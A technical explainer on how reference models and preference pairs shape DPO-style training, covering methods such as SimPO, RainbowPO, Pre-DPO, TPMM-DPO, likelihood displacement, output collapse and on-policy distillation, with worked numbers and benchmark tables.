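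One study trained a Llama model with Mistral as a second reference, and a Mistral model with Llama as a second reference, on three small datasets. Accuracy on unseen pairs was higher than with DPO in all six cases, by 0.3 to 6.5 points. Adding up a separate DPO loss for each reference did worse than ordinary DPO in four of the six. This accuracy compares implicit rewards, so a different baseline can raise it even if the model writes the same answers. GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness, which are more direct evidence, put the two-reference method 13.7% ahead of DPO.

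These results qualify the 2024 conclusion about similarity. A reference from another model family can help, at least when clipping keeps it close to the starting checkpoint.

### A mixture with a constant margin

SimPO has no reference model, but its loss still contains a baseline. It divides each response's log-probability by the response's length, which gives a per-token margin

δ = log π(y₊ | x)/|y₊| − log π(y₋ | x)/|y₋|

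and minimizes

L = −log σ(βδ − γ)

where γ is a constant target. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, interpret γ as a hidden reference that favors the chosen response by the same amount on every pair. With β at 2.5 and γ at 1.2, that amount is 1.2/2.5 = 0.48 per token, so this imaginary reference makes the chosen response's tokens about 1.6 times as likely on average.

RainbowPO mixes the imaginary reference with the real one. If w is the real reference's share, the baseline for the per-token margin is

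b = w·δ_ref + (1 − w)·γ/β

Setting w to 0 gives SimPO, and setting it to 1 gives DPO with length normalization. If w is 0.5 and the starting checkpoint's per-token margin is −0.2, the baseline is 0.14, so the mixture favors the chosen response even though the starting checkpoint favors the rejected one.

The benefit of mixing depends on the judge. When Zhao and colleagues added the mixture to length-normalized DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 44.3 to 47.5 with GPT-4 as the judge, but only from 61.4 to 61.9 with Llama-3-70B. Removing the mixture from the full method, which also rescales the loss for each pair, lowered the GPT-4 score from 51.7 to 50.5 but raised the Llama score from 63.9 to 64.6. Removing length normalization lowered the score by about 6 points with either judge, so length normalization contributes much more than the mixture.

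### A guiding reference

A developer without a suitable stronger model can train one. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, first train the starting checkpoint with DPO or SimPO and freeze the result as the guide. They then return to the original checkpoint and train it again with DPO on the same pairs, using the guide as the reference. Each pair has the weight

σ(β(Δ_guide − Δ))

Suppose two pairs each start with a margin of −20, and the first round of training raises one to −5 and lowers the other to −25. At β = 0.1, the second round gives them initial weights of 0.82 and 0.38. It thus gives more weight to pairs the model made progress on in the first round, and less to those that are difficult or conflict with the rest of the data.

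Across four models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the second round scored an average of 2.5 points higher than the first on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2. Extra training does not explain the gain. On two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, two passes of ordinary DPO scored 11.0 and 35.2, while the guided version scored 12.5 and 39.3 with the same total computation.

The theoretical optimum doesn't explain the gain either. As with reference resets in RLHF, two rounds have the same optimum as a single run with a smaller β, whose 1/β is the sum of the two rounds' 1/β values. For one of the Llama models, Pan and colleagues used a β of 0.005 and then 0.05, which is equivalent to a single run at about 0.0045. That is close to the 0.005 of the first round alone, so the gain probably comes from the order and strength of the updates.

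The guide works best on pairs it has seen. When Pan and colleagues split a dataset in half, a guide trained on the first half raised the score on that half from 11.6 to 13.9, while one trained on the second half raised it to 12.9. But on the second half, the best score with a guide was only 0.2 points above ordinary DPO.

### No reference

Simply deleting the reference margin from the DPO loss does not make the policy free of a reference. Liu and colleagues show that the resulting method maximizes

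E_π[r(x, y)] + β · H(π)

where H is entropy. Up to a constant, this is RLHF with a reference that gives every possible response the same probability, so fluent text has no advantage over gibberish.

In their 2024 test on Mistral 7B, this version scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, even though it ranked more of the pairs correctly (70% against 61%). Its answers were also about twice as long. A third version used the starting model's probability of the response without the prompt as the reference. It scored 13.63, and its answers were only slightly longer than DPO's, which suggests that a reference can restrain length even if it ignores the prompt.

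Practical methods without a reference model restrain training in other ways. SimPO uses length normalization and a target margin. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that SimPO's reward also ranks responses by the likelihood the model uses to generate text, whereas DPO's reward often ranks them differently.

*ORPO* (2024) combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning. If p(y) is the average per-token probability of a response (the geometric mean), its loss is

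L = −log p(y₊) − λ · log σ( log [p(y₊)/(1 − p(y₊))] − log [p(y₋)/(1 − p(y₋))] )

The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, which keeps it close to sensible text. The second term compares odds instead of probabilities, which suppresses the rejected response less. For example, if the chosen response has a probability of 0.5, a ratio of 3 requires lowering the rejected response's probability to 0.17 when the loss compares probabilities, but only to 0.25 when it compares odds.

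Whether reference-free methods such as ORPO and SimPO beat DPO depends partly on how well developers tune DPO. An earlier DPO model with β at 0.1 had scored below ORPO, but when Liu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01, DPO scored higher (16.25 against 14.7). Later results are better for SimPO, though they vary by model. Pan and colleagues found it 2.6 and 9.9 points ahead of DPO on two models fine-tuned from base versions, but 2.5 and 0.5 points behind on two instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models learned from pairs with smaller differences in length, so SimPO's length normalization may have had less to correct.

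Dropping the reference mainly makes training less robust. According to Pan and colleagues, SimPO needs stricter training conditions to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before. Replacing the reference with an imitation term has drawbacks too. Zhao and colleagues found that adding such a term to length-normalized DPO, which still had its reference, lowered its score from 44.3 to 39.9.

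### The options side by side

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* compares several of these methods with its own method, HyPO, which replaces negative reference margins with zero. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" means the researchers fine-tuned a base model before preference training, and "Instruct" means they started from the developer's chat model.

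| Method | Reference | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Starting checkpoint | 24.3 | 40.9 | 22.6 | 35.1 |
| SimPO | None | 30.7 | 46.0 | 27.3 | 38.4 |
| RainbowPO | Mixture with a constant | 30.3 | 46.7 | 28.4 | 35.7 |
| TR-DPO | Moving | 31.8 | 46.7 | 24.9 | 36.5 |
| HyPO | Stronger model, clipped | 34.7 | 49.5 | 32.8 | 38.9 |

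HyPO ranks first and DPO last on all four models, but the order of the methods between them varies by model.

HyPO's lead does not isolate the effect of clipping, because the method has two other advantages. Its reference is a model of the same architecture already trained with SimPO, and its loss requires each policy margin to exceed the clipped baseline by an extra 10. On Llama-3-8B Base, HyPO's score fell from 34.7 to 33.2 without the extra margin and to 29.3 without the SimPO-trained reference. The score of 29.3 is still 5 points above DPO's, but below those of SimPO, RainbowPO and TR-DPO.

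The comparison also omits DPO with the same SimPO-trained reference. Pan and colleagues tested that combination on other models, where it raised DPO's score from 10.5 to 18.1 on Llama 3.2 3B and from 24.8 to 37.2 on Qwen 2.5 7B, both fine-tuned from base versions. These gains are similar to HyPO's 10.4-point lead over DPO on Llama-3-8B Base, so a better reference alone might account for much of that lead. The evidence is weaker for the instruction-tuned versions, where the same change lowered one score by 1.3 points and raised the other by 2.4.

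### How errors pass from one round to the next

In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses after each round, a judge or reward model turns them into preference pairs, and the latest policy becomes the reference for the next round. Anything the policy learned from wrong labels then becomes part of the baseline.

Suppose a wrong label lowers a pair's margin from 5 to −5, the resulting policy becomes the new reference, and the next round has the correct label for a similar pair. When the policy's margin has recovered to −1, it is 4 above the new reference's margin, so at β = 0.1 the pair's weight is 0.40. It is still 6 below the original reference's margin, which would give a weight of 0.65. Updating the reference therefore weakens the correction of the earlier mistake.

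Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, try to limit this by merging the policies from all rounds so far into one reference:

θ_ref = a₀·θ₀ + a₁·θ₁ + … + a_T·θ_T

Here θ_t denotes the parameters of the policy after round t, and the weights a_t are positive and add up to 1. The method learns these weights so that the merged model favors the chosen responses, with an entropy bonus that prevents one policy from getting all the weight.

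To test this, Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds and swapped the labels on a random share of pairs. The table shows how often a GPT-4.1-nano judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Swapped labels | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
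| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With no swapped labels, iterative DPO improved in every round, so replacing the reference does not itself cause the decline. With 10% or 30% swapped, performance peaked in the second round and then fell, which is consistent with the account of inherited errors. The last row is different because most of its labels are wrong, so a model that follows them should get worse each round even if random errors don't accumulate.

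Merging helped by 6.9 points even with no labels swapped, so it must do more than dilute the effect of wrong labels. The learned weights also mattered, since a simple average reached only 63.7 with 10% of labels swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels carry no information, so merging had almost nothing to preserve. These results come from a single small model.

### Choosing a reference

For a developer starting out, the evidence favors using the starting checkpoint as the reference and tuning β before trying anything more complicated. Lowering β was enough to reverse the ranking of DPO and ORPO, and almost any alternative can look good next to poorly tuned DPO. Length normalization is also worth trying when chosen and rejected responses differ much in length.

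If there is enough computing power for a second run, the best-supported upgrade is a reference from the same model family that has already had preference training. Pre-DPO uses such a reference as its guide and needs no outside model. The developer should then retune β, probably upward. A moving reference makes more sense when the labels are reliable. Developers using iterative DPO should compare each round's model with the previous one, because the last round may not be the best.

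These recommendations may not apply to much larger models, because most of the experiments trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the largest had 12 billion. Nearly all the scores come from automated judges, and Zhao and colleagues report that the standard AlpacaEval 2 judge agrees with people only 68.5% of the time, so differences of a point or two between methods are a poor basis for choosing a reference. Win rates also don't measure whether the policy has picked up the reference's biases or lack of diversity, so developers who care about those have to test for them separately.

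## What do preference pairs teach, and what do they leave uncontrolled?

The reference policy is one of two baselines in DPO. The other is the rejected response, and changing it can change what the model learns even if the prompt, the chosen response and the reference stay the same.

### Learning every difference in a pair

Suppose a user asks when the First World War ended. The chosen response is "Certainly! The First World War ended on November 11, 1918, when Germany signed an armistice." The rejected response is "1918." Both are correct. The rater may have wanted the exact date, but the chosen response is also longer, opens with "Certainly!" and comes from a different model. The pair doesn't show which difference mattered to the rater, so DPO favors all of them.

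Across a dataset, the most consistent differences between chosen and rejected responses produce the strongest signal. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, the chosen response is longer in all ten, opens with "Certainly!" in eight, and avoids the rejected response's factual error in three. In a simple model where each feature adds a fixed amount to a response's log-probability, the first DPO update changes the weights of length, opening and correctness in the ratio 10 to 8 to 3. A long, wrong answer that opens with "Certainly!" then gains 18 units, while a short, correct answer without that opening gains 3.

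### Gains from two weak responses

DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so the chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that pairs of weak responses can improve a model whose own responses are already as good as either of them. They first tested this with a feature they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer.

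| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model toward three headings. DPO used pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two. It pushed the model past three until nearly every word was a heading, because the pairs favored more headings without setting a limit.

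Extrapolation is more useful when the preferred and rejected answers differ in quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open instruction-tuned model, to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without a judge checking which were better. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation, gave 63.0.

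Llama 3.2 3B's own average was 57.5, about the same as Tülu's before training, but the two models differed widely on some benchmarks. On MATH, the 3B model scored 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2, so some of the chosen answers were better than Tülu's own. Grade-school math gives cleaner evidence that Tülu can improve when the chosen answers come from a model no better than itself. Training on pairs that preferred the 3B model's answers to those of the 1B version raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the 3B model scored only 75.7. Preferring Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers to those of the 0.5B version also raised Tülu's overall average by 2.1 points, even though the 1.5B model was 11.4 points weaker than Tülu.

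Geng and colleagues then compared 21 pairings of Qwen models, with GPT-4o rating the answers on a five-point scale. The benefit grew with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Two pairings, which preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model, made Tülu worse. In these two cases, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the model's own, making them less likely suppresses good behavior.

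They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a linear classifier. The student and its two teachers are directions, and each one's accuracy depends on its cosine similarity with the ideal direction. Teachers with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 are right about 60% and 53% of the time, while a student with a similarity of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one leaves a vector with a component of 0.2 along the ideal direction, so a small step along that vector can still improve the student, provided the rest of the vector doesn't reinforce the student's errors. Random directions in many dimensions usually meet this condition, but language models trained on overlapping text may share errors, so the condition is less certain to hold for them.

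### Canceling differences in style

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied a case where the chosen and rejected responses differ mainly in style. They trained a model on new documents, then used DPO to improve its recall of them. The chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected response was the model's own. But about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, as were 85% on AToKE, which tests facts that change over time. On these pairs, ordinary DPO makes a correct answer less likely because of its length and wording.

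Their remedy uses a language-model judge to find pairs in which the rejected answer is correct, then swaps the two responses. If p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, each swapped pair has the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

Suppose two of five pairs differ in both fact and style, and the other three differ only in style. Ordinary DPO gets two units of factual signal and five of style. Dropping the three style-only pairs leaves two units of each. If we instead swap the chosen and rejected responses in those three pairs and give each a weight of 2/3, two units of factual signal remain and the style signal is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0.

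| Training | QuALITY accuracy | AToKE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 56.21% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.53% | 73.8% |
| DPO corrected for length only | 57.32% | Not reported |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17% | 98.2% |

The QuALITY figures come from the best checkpoints, and the figure for ordinary DPO also uses its best learning rate. At the original DPO paper's learning rate, ordinary DPO reached only 52.77%. Correcting for length recovered some of the gain but shortened the answers to about two words, while the style-debiased model wrote about 200 words and gave its reasons.

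The AToKE result is stronger evidence than the QuALITY result. Yamamoto and Kawahara used a single random seed on AToKE, but they found the same ordering on two other base models. On QuALITY, three seeds averaged 58.55% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The cancellation is exact only for the average gradient at the start of training, and it assumes that every pair has the same difference in style. That assumption is plausible when one model writes all the rejected answers and the chosen answers follow one template, but less so for ordinary preference data. Swapping also lowers the probability of the reference answers, including the token that ends them. Yamamoto and Kawahara had to exclude this token from the loss to prevent endless repetition, but by the end of training 14% of answers still repeated until the length limit.

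### The unmodified model as the rejected response

Character training gives a chatbot a consistent persona. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's ordinary behavior as the baseline. The paper describes each of 11 personas, such as loving, sarcastic or malicious, in a list of about ten first-person statements. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, generated the chosen responses with instructions to follow the list, while the model in training generated the rejected responses without those instructions.

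This contrast changes both the persona and the writer. Before training, the three models' rankings of about 150 character traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving persona, the correlation was 0.87. The persona could explain the convergence, but so could the shared teacher, GLM, especially since it also judged which traits the answers expressed.

Character training also changed some benchmark scores, although Maiya and colleagues conclude that it hardly affects general ability. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, Qwen 2.5 7B improved by about 8 points with the malicious persona and 11 with each of the other two they tested. Since the score rose with all three personas, the gain probably came from something their datasets had in common, such as the teacher, the prompts or the format. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, training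 on the loving persona lowered the same model's score from 54.7 to 47.4.

Using GLM without the persona instructions to generate the rejected responses would isolate the persona better, but training would no longer push directly against the student's own default answers.

DPO was also only part of the method, which then fine-tuned the model on its descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, using no rejected responses. In one test, the original model answered first and the trained model had to continue in character. A classifier recognized the intended persona with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.66 to 0.84 after DPO and 0.86 to 0.95 after the further fine-tuning.

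### Both responses can become less likely

Features shared by both responses are a separate problem. As with Bradley–Terry rewards, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Suppose the reference gives the chosen and rejected responses log-probabilities of −100 and −110, and β is 0.1.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
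|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −100 | −110 | 10 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −95 | −115 | 20 | 0.31 |
| Policy B | −150 | −170 | 20 | 0.31 |

DPO assigns policies A and B the same loss, although B is e⁵⁰ times less likely than the reference to give the chosen response. The probability taken from the chosen response goes to responses outside the pair, which the loss does not constrain.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses. To see where it moves, they trained models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

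This happens because of the model's last layer, which stores a vector for each token. The dot product of a token's vector with the final hidden state is the token's *logit*, the score that is then converted to a probability. DPO moves the hidden state toward the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's.

Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", where the first number runs from denial to agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), which points toward agreement. If the hidden state moves by (2, 0), the logit of "No" falls by 2, that of "Never" falls by 4 and that of "Yes" rises by 2. A model that started at 90% "No", 5% "Never" and 5% "Yes" ends at 25%, 0.2% and 75%. It now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly than before, but usually says "Yes". (Real training also changes the token vectors, which this example holds fixed.)

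Preference pairs meant to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO to refuse such requests, using pairs of responses that each model had generated. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

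To identify the pairs responsible, they measure similarity inside the model:

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the final hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Pairs with high scores produced the most displacement, whereas similarity in wording did not predict it. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals.

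### Why the two probabilities move together

Changing the model's parameters to favor one response also affects similar ones. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that a small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

chosen: C · (‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋)

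rejected: C · (g₊ · g₋ − ‖g₋‖²)

where C is a positive number. They call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient gradient entanglement.

| ‖g₊‖² | ‖g₋‖² | g₊ · g₋ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2C | −7C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −C | −4C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +C |

The margin grows in every row, but both probabilities move as intended only in the top row. In the bottom row, the rejected response becomes more likely, which is dangerous if that response is harmful. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarize, they saw the two probabilities rise together in some cases and fall together in others. They often found a larger gradient for the rejected response, in which case both probabilities fall. In their analysis, the product g₊ · g₋ grows as the responses share more tokens.

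*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where probability may go when training pushes an option down. The option's logit falls, and every other option's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows a step of the same size applied to each of two options.

| Option | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
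| A | 70% | 87.4% | 48.0% |
| B | 20% | 9.2% | 37.3% |
| C | 9% | 3.3% | 13.5% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

Although D had only 1% of the probability, pushing it down more than halved the probabilities of B and C and shifted what they lost to A. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down a likely option such as A spreads its probability over the others.

In DPO, the push toward the chosen response offsets some of the squeezing. When a chosen and a rejected token follow the same text, their effects on all other logits cancel exactly. Once the responses diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the effects cancel only partly.

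Ren and Sutherland argue that this is why DPO often works better on the model's own responses, which are less likely to have tiny probabilities. When the pairs come from elsewhere, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) recommends extending the earlier fine-tuning data to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO lowers their probability. But the refusal experiment also used the model's own responses, and training on them still caused harm because the preferred and rejected responses were too similar. Developers therefore have to check both how likely the rejected response is and how much it differs from the preferred one.

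### A shift that the margin misses

Squeezing favors tokens that were already likely, so it cannot explain why a trained model would endlessly repeat a token that was once extremely unlikely. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) traces such a collapse to a change in hidden states that chosen and rejected responses share.

Researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. The loss compared the average log-probability per token of each response and used no reference model. On unseen lists, the trained model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in almost every answer.

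To find the cause, they subtracted the base model's final hidden state from the trained model's at each position and averaged the differences. This average, the *common-mode offset*, pointed in almost the same direction for different prompts, and the offsets for chosen and rejected responses had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.996.

Adding the offset to the base model lowered the scores of both chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token in the four collapsing runs examined. (A fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.) The margin between chosen and rejected scores moved by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list, so the loss provided little training signal to correct the shift.

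The offset adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and the amount is largest for tokens whose vectors are long or point the same way. Li and colleagues define the *dose* for a token as

dose = logit gain from the offset / base model's lead over the token

where the gain and the lead are both relative to the base model's top token. If that token leads "textt" by 20 nats and the offset gives "textt" a relative gain of 24, the dose is 1.2 and "textt" moves into first place. The offset is nearly the same everywhere, so this happens at position after position. In 510 snapshots of training, no token took over most positions while its median dose was below one. A dose above one was not always enough, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 without collapsing.

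Four interventions tested whether the offset causes the collapse:

- **Separating it.** The offset alone, added to the base model's hidden states, put the repeated token first at nearly every position of the rejected responses. The rest of the change rarely did.
- **Injecting it.** An untrained copy of the base model repeated the token on every held-out prompt once the offset was present. Random directions of the same length had no such effect. With the component for that token removed, the offset made the model collapse onto a different one.
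- **Hiding it from the loss.** During training, the researchers subtracted the offset from the hidden states used to score rejected responses. It stayed large but turned away from the token vectors, and no token took over.
- **Removing it.** Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits of a collapsed model cut degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

These tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse once it is large enough. They are weaker evidence about why the offset grows. Supervised fine-tuning without any ranking also produced a shared offset, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4.

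The same loss led to collapse in 14 of 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, although some collapsed only after six times the usual training. Two of the three that did not collapse received at most three times the usual training.

### Which losses collapse?

Standard DPO at its usual setting did not collapse. Li and colleagues compared several losses on Llama-2-7B using the same UltraFeedback pairs. In the table, the stopping margin is the gap per token at which the training signal has almost vanished. The last column shows how often a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

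| Loss | Stopping margin (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate answers | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, triple training | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, triple training | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

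Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made almost no difference. A reference changes the starting margin, but any shift common to both responses still cancels.

DPO's protection comes from how early its training signal fades. The signal nearly vanishes once β times the margin reaches about 5. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so at β = 0.1 this happens at a margin of 50 nats for the whole response, or about 0.3 nats per token for an average response of 182 tokens. With per-token scores and β = 0.12, the margin would have to reach about 42 nats per token.

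By the same calculation, lowering DPO's β to 0.01 raises its stopping margin to about 2.7 nats per token, slightly above SimPO's. So although DPO resists collapse at the usual β, it may not at much smaller values. This would fit the degenerate output that Liu, Liu and Cohan saw from Tulu 2 at β = 0.005.

The poor SimPO results come from models that had no prior instruction tuning. When Li and colleagues started from SimPO's fine-tuned checkpoint and used its published settings, a reward model scored the trained model's answers higher 63% of the time. With three times as much training, this fell to 34%, although no single token came to dominate the output.

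Across 17 Llama-2 runs, the models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to produce worse answers, so choosing models by ranking accuracy would have favored the wrong ones. The rank correlation between accuracy and the reward model's preference was −0.78, and a second reward model gave −0.79. These runs used different losses and included collapsed models, so the correlation does not mean that better ranking always harms a model. But it agrees with the earlier DPO experiments, in which ranking accuracy kept rising while win rates fell.

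### Remedies and warning signs

Developers cannot simply drop the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues found that imitating weak chosen responses made models worse in their experiments, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that training against rejected responses may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

A common compromise is to add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response, which limits how far its probability falls. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out similar pairs raised refusal rates more. Yuan and colleagues instead propose normalizing the two gradients or applying the loss only to selected tokens. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* aims to counter squeezing with an optimizer that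 avoids regions where small changes in the logits sharply change the loss.

For the per-token loss, Li and colleagues combined the imitation term with offset control, which hides the offset and penalizes its size or its effect on the vocabulary. On the driving data with triple training, 71% of the probability that training displaced went to one rare token when they used the imitation term alone. With offset control, the largest share was 20%, on an ordinary token. But 6–12% of the answers were degenerate with offset control, compared with 2% with the imitation term alone. On UltraFeedback, the two versions did about equally well against the base model (64% and 65%). Offset control clearly removes the hidden concentration of probability, but these results do not show that it improves the answers over the imitation term alone.

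During training, developers should track the margin and check that the chosen response's implicit reward stays positive, which means the trained model still gives that response a higher probability than the reference model does. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for a customer-service agent. The table shows three of them.

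| Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy on pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Better task performance |
| −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Overfitting |
| −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Severe loss of earlier abilities |

The worst model had the largest margin and the highest accuracy. Tang found that the sign of the chosen reward was more useful than either measure for choosing a checkpoint. A negative chosen reward is a sensible warning sign, but zero is not an established threshold, because the study used only one model and 161 preference pairs and reports no error bars.

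A positive chosen reward does not rule out collapse either. In the ECHO experiments, Gemma-2-9B gave the chosen responses a higher probability after training, but forms of the word "crash" dominated 11 of 12 saved answers. Standard repetition counts missed this case, so developers should also generate answers at regular intervals and read some of them.

The offset can give an earlier warning. In seven of nine model lineages, the token that eventually took over was among the eight tokens that the offset raised most before the collapse, in one case 1,200 steps ahead. Computing the offset requires only the base model and the current checkpoint, but Li and colleagues have so far tested it as a warning only on completed runs.

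## How does the reference model change what a student learns from a teacher?

A preference pair gives a model one comparison between two whole responses. Distillation gives much more detailed feedback, because a *teacher* model can score every token that a *student* model writes. The older form of distillation trains the student on text from the teacher. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the responses itself, and each token gets the score

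log π_T(token) − log π(token)

where π_T is the teacher, π is the student, and both probabilities depend on the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the score is −1.61 and training makes the token less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on the situations its own mistakes lead to, which the teacher's answers may never cover.

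### Distillation as reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation maximizes the average score of the student's responses:

E_π[log π_T(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

There is no reference model in this formula. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang and colleagues introduce one by adding and subtracting log π_ref(y | x), which leaves the value unchanged:

E_π[log (π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] − D(π ‖ π_ref)

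This is the RLHF objective with the log-ratio of teacher to reference as the reward and β = 1. The reference cancels at this value of β. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) adds the condition that the teacher and the reference both give positive probability to every token the student might use.

The reference starts to matter when developers multiply the reward by a weight λ:

J(π) = λ · E_π[log (π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] − D(π ‖ π_ref)

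Here λ is 1/β, so the KL-regularized optimum from RLHF gives

log π*(y | x) = λ · log π_T(y | x) + (1 − λ) · log π_ref(y | x) + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. With λ between 0 and 1, the student ends up between the reference and the teacher. With λ above 1, the reference's coefficient is negative, so the student moves past the teacher and away from the reference. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation. In training, it adds (λ − 1) · log(π_T/π_ref) to each token's score.

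### One teacher, opposite changes

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.6. The table shows the probability that the optimal student gives that first token.

| Reference's probability | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

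With the same teacher and λ = 1.5, a reference at 0.3 raises the student to 0.74, above the teacher, while a reference at 0.7 lowers it to 0.55. At λ = 2, the student with the 0.7 reference gives more probability to the token that is less likely under the teacher.

The negative coefficient also reverses the effect of a collapsed reference. Suppose the teacher gives two good answers equal probability, but the reference has collapsed onto the first and makes it nine times as likely as the second. In RLHF, a student with equal rewards for both answers would keep that 9 to 1 ratio. With extrapolation at λ = 1.5, the student's second answer becomes three times as likely as its first. This restores the second answer but overshoots the teacher's even split.

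### Merging specialists into one student

Yang and colleagues first tested extrapolation with teachers trained from the student model. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B, an open model, once for mathematics and once for code. They then distilled both specialists into the original model, which also served as the reference. The table shows average scores on four mathematics and three code benchmarks.

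| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist in that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Weight extrapolation (ExPO) | 45.0 | 62.6 |
| On-policy distillation, λ = 1 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
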